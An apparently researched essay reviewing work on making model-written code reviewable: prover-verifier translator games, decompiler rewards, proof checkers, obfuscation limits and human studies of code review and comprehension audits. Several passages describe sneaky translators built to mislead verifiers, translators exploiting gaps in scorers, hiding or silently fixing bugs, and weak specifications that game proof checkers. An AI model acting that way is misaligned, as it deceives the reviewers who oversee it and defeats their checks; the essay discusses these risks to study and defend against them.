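The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. However, the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that copies this number correctly will keep the solver's accuracy even if it garbles the steps before it.

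The 22.3% figure probably overstates how much accuracy is lost in the original game. The prover could not reason before starting its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of the lost accuracy. Their version also used different models and a different training method from the original. They stopped it at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. A fairer comparison would let the prover work out its answer privately before writing the proof.

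Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They give one example, a problem that asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today.

| Translation | Working shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, before training | 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
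| Faithful, after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 168 |
| Sneaky, after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |

The trained faithful translator left out the addition that produces the answer. Its steps now match the sneaky translator's, so a reader has to do the addition to find out which answer is right. That is easy here, but in a long solution the missing step could be the one that most needs checking. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

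A stricter definition of faithfulness would have ruled out the omission. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares rewritten arithmetic by turning each solution into a graph. Each point is a calculation, such as 12 + 8 = 20, and links show which calculations depend on others. Two rewrites count as having the same content only if their graphs match. The trained translation of the library problem would fail this test because it leaves out the addition in the solver's working.

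### What faithfulness would mean for code

Kim and Lee's definition covers only the final answer, so a translator can discard the solver's reasoning and invent a new argument. This may be harmless in mathematics, because a valid argument is a good reason to believe the answer however the solver found it, just as a shortened Lean proof is as good as the long one.

A program has no final answer separate from its working, so a faithful translation has to be equivalent to the original, doing the same thing on every allowed input. Kirchner and colleagues describe their method as fully general provided there is "a finite set of final answer labels", but the behaviour of a whole program is hard to reduce to one label.

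The faithful translator would also be harder to score than the sneaky one. A single input with a wrong result can show that the sneaky translator's program is wrong. An automated scorer would have to establish that the faithful translator's program is equivalent to the original solution, which practical checks can rarely do. The faithful translator could then learn to exploit gaps in the checks, for instance by dropping special cases that the scorer never tries.

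If a solver's program contains a bug, a good translation keeps the bug and makes it easier to see. But training the translator to get a high score from the verifier encourages it to hide the bug or fix it without disclosing the change. The scorer therefore has to compare the translation with the original program as well as with the task.

### Training on code so far

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) is the closest attempt to play such a game with code, though its prover discusses the code without rewriting it. Hammond and Adam-Day had a model insert a subtle bug into half of a set of Python solutions to programming problems, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, as the prover, then exchanged messages with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its description. In the main version, the prover tries to get every program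 accepted, whether or not it is correct.

After eight rounds of training, the best versions of the game improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. This suggests that a weak verifier can benefit from questioning a stronger, untrusted model. The prover's messages are more like explanations than rewrites, though, and the experiment didn't test whether people could use them.

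Decompiler researchers have trained models that do rewrite code, but without a sneaky translator. Their rewards show that behaviour is hard to score. *SK2Decompile* (2025) rewards code that compiles and resembles the human-written source in its data layout and names. Liu and colleagues point out in their decompiler study that this reward doesn't test the function on new inputs. This system produced the faulty `decode6`, which stored two quantities in one variable.

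Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, added tests to the reward. Each attempt earns

0.5 × validity + 1.0 × execution + 0.3 × structure + 0.2 × data flow

Validity is 1 for a proper C function. Execution is 1 if the code passes every test, −0.3 if it gives a wrong result, −0.6 if it crashes or runs too long, and −1 if it doesn't compile. The last two parts, each from 0 to 1, measure how closely the code resembles the human-written source. A valid function that fails a test can earn at most 0.7, however closely it resembles the source, while one that passes every test earns at least 1.5.

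A translation can still earn full marks with an error that the tests miss. In the decompiler study, the tests supplied with three common benchmarks missed 3% to 45% of the divergences that fuzzing found. The evidence on AutoDecompiler conflicts. Its developers report that the mid-sized version passed the tests on 72.86% of functions when working directly from machine code. The decompiler study found that its output built for only 7% of library functions and matched the original for 2%. That study also got far lower build rates on the standard benchmarks than the developers did, so a difference in set-up probably explains much of the gap.

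### Rewarding readability only after a check

In *D-LiFT*, Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025) came closest to training a translator for readable code. Before training, three small general-purpose models broke between 34% and 54% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled correctly. A stronger model made a subtler mistake, reading the error code `0x16` (22 in decimal) as 16 and so replacing "invalid argument" with "device busy". The new version had better names and a simpler loop, but it retried after the wrong error.

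D-LiFT's reward makes readability count only if the rewrite passes a series of checks:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The rewrite doesn't compile | −3 |
| It can return a different value | −2 |
| It makes a different number of calls to outside functions | −1.5 |
| It passes all three checks | Between −1 and 1, depending on readability |

The behaviour checks use symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out a formula for the result along each path through the code. A solver then looks for an input for which the rewrite's formula and the original's give different results. Unlike a single test, this covers many inputs at once.

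The check finished on 80.7% of 1,948 functions. When the researchers examined 100 of those by hand, its verdicts were about 94.5% accurate. The check assumes that every outside function returns the same fixed value, and it counts calls without comparing their arguments, so a rewrite that sent an email to the wrong person could pass.

Training used 300 functions that Ghidra had decompiled correctly. The trained models improved 55.3% more functions than the untrained ones, but improvement was measured with the same score used as the training reward. The readability part of that score is a formula based on features such as commas per line and `goto` labels. Its weights come from earlier surveys of readers, but no one judged the new code. A model can learn to score well on such a formula without making code clearer.

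As a safeguard, D-LiFT also scores the decompiler's own output alongside the rewrites and keeps whichever scores highest, so a user gets the original back if every rewrite scores lower. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) adopts the rule that code must pass an accuracy check before it gets credit for readability.

Ordinary refactoring has had less attention. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes a model rewarded for producing code that compiles and contains a refactoring. The number of successful unit tests rose from 41 to 66, although the reward didn't measure the code's behaviour. Some of that gain may come from more of the code compiling.

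### Using a proof checker as the verifier

A program that checks proofs can replace the learned verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model to write code together with a proof that the code meets a given specification. Verus, a tool for part of the Rust language, accepts the result only if the proof holds. A translator could use the same check but add only the proof and leave the solver's code unchanged, so its output would automatically be equivalent to the original.

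The specifications and proofs needed for this kind of check are hard to write. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming problems. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 97.51% when it had to write only the code, 57.16% for specifications, 13.82% for proofs and 6.76% when it had to produce all three. Newer models may do considerably better, but in May the check still couldn't be used on most correct programs.

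A model may also learn to win approval without doing the intended work, for example by writing a specification so weak that almost any program meets it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore audits the submitted program separately and lets the audit overrule the proof checker.

### Why no translator can work on every program

Cryptography would limit even a perfectly trained translator. An obfuscator does the opposite of a translator, turning a program into an equivalent one that is meant to be impossible to understand. If a good enough obfuscator exists, no practical translator will be able to make some programs understandable.

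Ideally, obfuscated code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it. Barak and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses a program *A* that returns a secret value on one secret input and 0 on all others, and a program *B* that takes another program as input and returns 1 if that program gives the secret value on the secret input, and 0 otherwise. People who can only run *A* and *B* will almost certainly see only zeros, but people who have the code of *A*, even obfuscated, can feed it to *B* and get 1.

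This shows only that one particular fact about some specially built programs can't be hidden. It gives no method for making a program readable, so it is less useful to translators than it sounds.

The same paper defined a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If one of two equivalent programs of the same size is obfuscated, no efficient method should be able to tell which one it was, except by guessing. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build an obfuscator that meets this goal if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

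Suppose the booking function has a back door that makes it return an empty list whenever a scrambling function *G* turns the input into a particular number *y*, and the function otherwise works normally.

1. If *G* can never produce *y*, the back door never opens. The function is then equivalent to a clean one, and after padding to the same size and obfuscation, nobody can tell them apart.
2. If *G* produces *y* from some secret input, the back door works. But with a suitable *G*, nobody can efficiently distinguish such a *y* from a random number, which *G* almost certainly can't produce.
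3. Putting these together, nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated function with a working back door from the obfuscated clean one.

If a translator and a reviewer each finish in a reasonable time, the two together are also an efficient method. If the translator gave the reviewer an accurate, readable version of each program, the reviewer would see the back door in one and not in the other, which would contradict step 3. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient translator can make every program reviewable.

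The argument concerns programs deliberately built to resist understanding. It gives no estimate of how often a translator would fail on code that is merely dense, badly named or too long. The 2020 obfuscator is also far too slow to use on ordinary software. The argument also applies only to a translator that starts from the finished code. An author who still has the readable source, the reasoning behind it or a proof can give these to the translator so that it doesn't have to recover them.

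A translator for code should therefore be able to report that it has failed. Kim and Lee's faithful translator doesn't have that option, because its reward always favours producing a solution with the solver's answer. A reported failure would give a reviewer good reason to send the code back and ask for a version that is readable from the start.

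## Whether people understand and judge the code better

Reviewers may still miss a bug in a rewrite that behaves exactly like the original and scores well on a readability formula. To test whether the rewrite helps them find bugs, an experimenter could take the booking function with `<` in place of `<=`, give half the reviewers the dense version and the other half a model's plain version with the same fault, and count how many in each half notice that back-to-back bookings no longer merge. The experimenter would also record how long each reviewer took and how sure they were.

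There seems to be no published experiment on whether people understand and judge working but hard-to-read code better after a model rewrites it. Researchers have tested related questions, with mostly discouraging results. These include how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them and whether explanations help them judge a line of code.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. They saw only short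 extracts of the code, and nobody had told them to expect questions.

The agent users finished the website faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (*p* < 0.002). If scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user would score below about 79% of chatbot users. The agent showed each edit as a diff and summarised what it had done, but the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have done even worse without these explanations.

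How the students reviewed the agent's edits seemed to matter:

| What the student did with the edits | Students | Average score on the questions | Average score on an earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected them or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
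| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Some students appear in more than one row. Those who went file by file also knew more to begin with, although a regression that controlled for this gave a result in the same direction. Even the students who went file by file scored below the chatbot users' average.

The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 63.5%, the lowest average among the study's four prompting styles. They may have asked because they were already lost, so the low average isn't evidence that the explanations did harm.

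Balepur and colleagues also found that agent users understood their code better when their final JavaScript files were shorter and had a smaller share of comment lines. This is the study's closest evidence on readability, but it is only a correlation among 27 people. Stronger students may have asked for less code, and students who let the agent add unrequested features may have been paying less attention. Many of the questions also tested memory, and a longer file contains more to remember even if every line is clear. Taken literally, the result on length would favour the dense booking function over the plain one.

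The students' written feedback is another reason not to delete comments. Several said that comments, modular structure or well-named functions had made their code easier to extend. One added that the comments had shown where new features should go, but that understanding everything was much harder without having fully reviewed the code.

In a second task, the students extended their websites with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent users started from better code but understood it less.

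*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes an experiment closer to bug-finding. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method unaided, produced another with help from a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted faults in all three programs, such as a number off by one or a negated condition, and asked the participants to find them. On average they found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had generated, and were 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

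Only 36% of the participants said they understood the code they wrote in the experiment better than the generated code, so many of them either understood both equally well or didn't notice a difference.

Both experiments compare ways of producing code, not two versions of the same code. They still suggest that rewriting has a drawback when the team already knows the original, because the team loses code that somebody remembers writing and has to work with a model's version instead.

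### Judging a line of code with and without an explanation

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested explanations directly. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. Some researchers hope that reviewers can read a few model-written assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program.

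The experiment had 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant judged about ten cases. A case consisted of a short Python function, a description of it, and an assertion about its result, and most cases also had a comment explaining the assertion in English. Participants could assume the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion was too. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions.

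One of the functions, `common`, returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, the incorrect assertion about it was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([x for x in l1
                      if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. But the expression on the right keeps both copies of 1 from the first list and gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails and stops a correct program. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion about the same function accepted it.

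Across all functions, participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. A team therefore learns very little from how sure a reviewer feels. Years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy.

At these rates, a reviewer's approval is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Suppose one assertion in ten is wrong and reviewers do as well as the participants did. Out of 1,000 assertions, they would accept about 665 of the 900 correct ones and 51 of the 100 incorrect ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. The reviewers would also reject about 235 correct assertions.

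Comments didn't help overall, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted they would. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly brought no significant improvement over no comment. Participants took longer with them, about 115 seconds compared with 94.

Incomplete comments may be worse than none. For `common`, one such comment described the result as the shared elements in sorted order but omitted that it has no duplicates. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with incomplete comments, significantly less often than with exact comments (*p* = 0.037). They were right 62.7% of the time with no comment, though the difference between incomplete comments and none could be chance. Yet incomplete comments made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99, *p* = 0.005). The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so I would treat the loss of accuracy as tentative.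 The possible loss is still worrying, because models' summaries of code often leave something out.

Ten other developers then thought aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. They usually started from the English description and checked the code against it, and many compared the two requirement by requirement. This works well when the assertion leaves out a requirement, but badly for the faulty assertion about `common`, which appears to cover sorting, sharing and duplicates. Developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and got 7 of those wrong. They mostly looked for an input that would break the assertion only once they suspected it. Looking for one before accepting the assertion seems a better habit, though the experiment didn't test that.

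The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The functions were short enough to fit in an online survey. An explanation could be more useful for a large program, where a reader has to decide where to look first.

Beginners are even more likely to assume that code does what it was meant to do. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 32 students who had finished one programming course to predict what model-written functions would return. The students predicted three results for each function, first from a description of the problem and then from the code. They got all three right in only 32.5% of 160 attempts, and did worse when the function had a bug. Although the researchers had warned them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave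 the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else.

Comments made no detectable difference here either, but the sample was small. More than half of the students said they had come across Python features they didn't know, such as list comprehensions and slices. A plain rewrite can remove these features, so it may help a beginner more than a professional who reads them easily.

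An explanation can also change how willing people are to accept the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

### Giving reviewers a model's help

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code under three conditions. They worked unaided, started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus, or started from a review meant to represent excellent automated support.

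The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and looked mainly at the places its review mentioned. They found no more of the serious problems than they did unaided. Neither kind of review saved time or changed their confidence. An explanation of how code works could steer attention in the same way, even though it isn't a list of possible faults. If a model's summary of `is_free` discusses the comparison of start and end times at length, the reviewer may never look at the indentation.

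An experiment of this size can easily miss a useful improvement. If a rewrite raised the share of reviewers who catch a certain bug from 50% to 65%, an experiment that gives each person one version would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Having each person review several programs reduces that number, but the 28-person experiment on split changes also had little chance of detecting a moderate gain.

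*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run on Meta's own code reviews, of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because the reviewers stopped to check them. The slowdown disappeared after Meta showed the suggestions in full only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. The trial didn't involve rewrites for readability, but a rewrite placed next to the original also gives reviewers something extra to check, so it has to save more reading time than it takes to check.

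Whether reviewers like a tool is easier to measure than whether it helps them understand and judge code, but it is less informative. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that offered a full review at the start to one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code. Balepur and colleagues' agent users also liked their tool and wanted to keep it, but they reported understanding their code less well than the chatbot users did.

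More trust in AI advice is an improvement only if the advice is reliable. The experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) varied how much explanation reviewers received and measured their trust. Its participants had no stake in the code, and some of the differences between conditions may have come from the particular pull requests rather than the explanations.

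### What reviewers want before they accept a change

Reviewers ask for explanations, particularly of AI-written refactorings. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if all automated checks had passed. The table shows the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

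| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| Refactoring that claims not to change behaviour | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Code that runs concurrently | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Complex new features | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

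The gap between ratings of human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower, 21 rated it higher, and 72 rated the two the same. Experience with code review had no detectable effect on how much lower people rated AI-written changes.

The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The question about AI-written changes always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation, so respondents may have read it as a different question from the first. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the differences upper bounds.

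The caution about refactorings makes sense, but a rewrite for readability could also be classed as "low-risk cleanup", which 73.6% would accept from an AI without further explanation. How closely anyone reviews a rewrite could therefore depend on what the team calls it, even though the risk is the same.

In the repositories Agarwal and colleagues examined, though, projects that allowed unreviewed changes were less cautious about agents' refactorings than about agents' bug fixes. The survey and the repositories cover different people, and some respondents may be describing how they think they should review rather than how they do.

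The survey also indicates what kind of explanation reviewers want. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague or generic, and 51.0% said the same of a very large one that nobody had split up. Before starting a review, 41.8% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. These answers fit practitioners' complaints that AI-written code comes without a reason. A model can write a more specific description, but a person still has to commit to maintaining the code.

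Knowing that code came from a model may not by itself improve the review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which some reviewers saw parts of a program labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same parts unlabelled. As the title indicates, reviewers who saw the label took longer but did not examine the code more closely.

### Comprehension audits

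If confidence is a poor guide to understanding, reviewers need to be asked questions that test what they understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose doing this at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where models now write most of the code. They worry that staff will approve work they don't understand, and that faults in it will end up in the next generation of models.

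In an analysis of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines changed in mid-2026 as in early 2024. This suggests that review is stretched, but better code or more automated review could also explain some of the fall, so it is only a hint that people understand less.

An audit examines what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, however many commits it took. It would work like this:

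1. Auditors with expert knowledge and long-term access to the company choose a contribution, either at random or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely.
2. They study the code, results and records, and prepare questions. The people responsible don't yet know about the audit.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes.
4. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they changed along the way. They may use AI tools to find and display things, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.
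5. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report. The team can appeal to a review board.

The team passes as a group, so different people can answer different questions. At least one person has to adequately answer each question about the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed. Somebody also has to show that they know the findings and the analysis of results well, and that the team thought them through. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

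If the gap is in a less important area, the team passes on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline. If a serious gap is in an important area, the team fails, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

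If 25% of contributions would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they see, which nobody has tested.

One objection is that teams could cram for the audit. The short notice is meant to prevent this, and the auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. A model's explanation could help the team pass if they read it during the original review, but should not help if they requested it after hearing about the audit. Another objection is that individual engineers would take the blame for a company's haste. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective and that the rules would forbid punishing anyone for a poor result. This ban may be hard to enforce when one person's answers have delayed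 a release.

The auditors' independence is a bigger problem. There are few leading AI companies, and auditors who depend on them for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose, but they acknowledge that the current system relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. They also argue that AI reviewers shouldn't replace human understanding altogether until there is strong evidence that AI review is adequate.

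Nobody has piloted the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. One risk is that a team passes by fluently describing what its code is meant to do. For example, someone could clearly and confidently describe how `is_free` checks every booking, and an auditor who had skimmed the function might agree. Bluffing is harder when the auditor asks about particular inputs. "What does it return for a room with no bookings?" has one right answer, which the auditor can check by running the code.

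Researchers could use the same kind of question to test rewrites. They could randomly give reviewers the original, a rewrite or an explanation, then ask them, without AI assistance, what the shipped code does on inputs chosen in advance. Some inputs should be ones where the rewrite or explanation is wrong about the original, because a reading aid could do more harm than good there.
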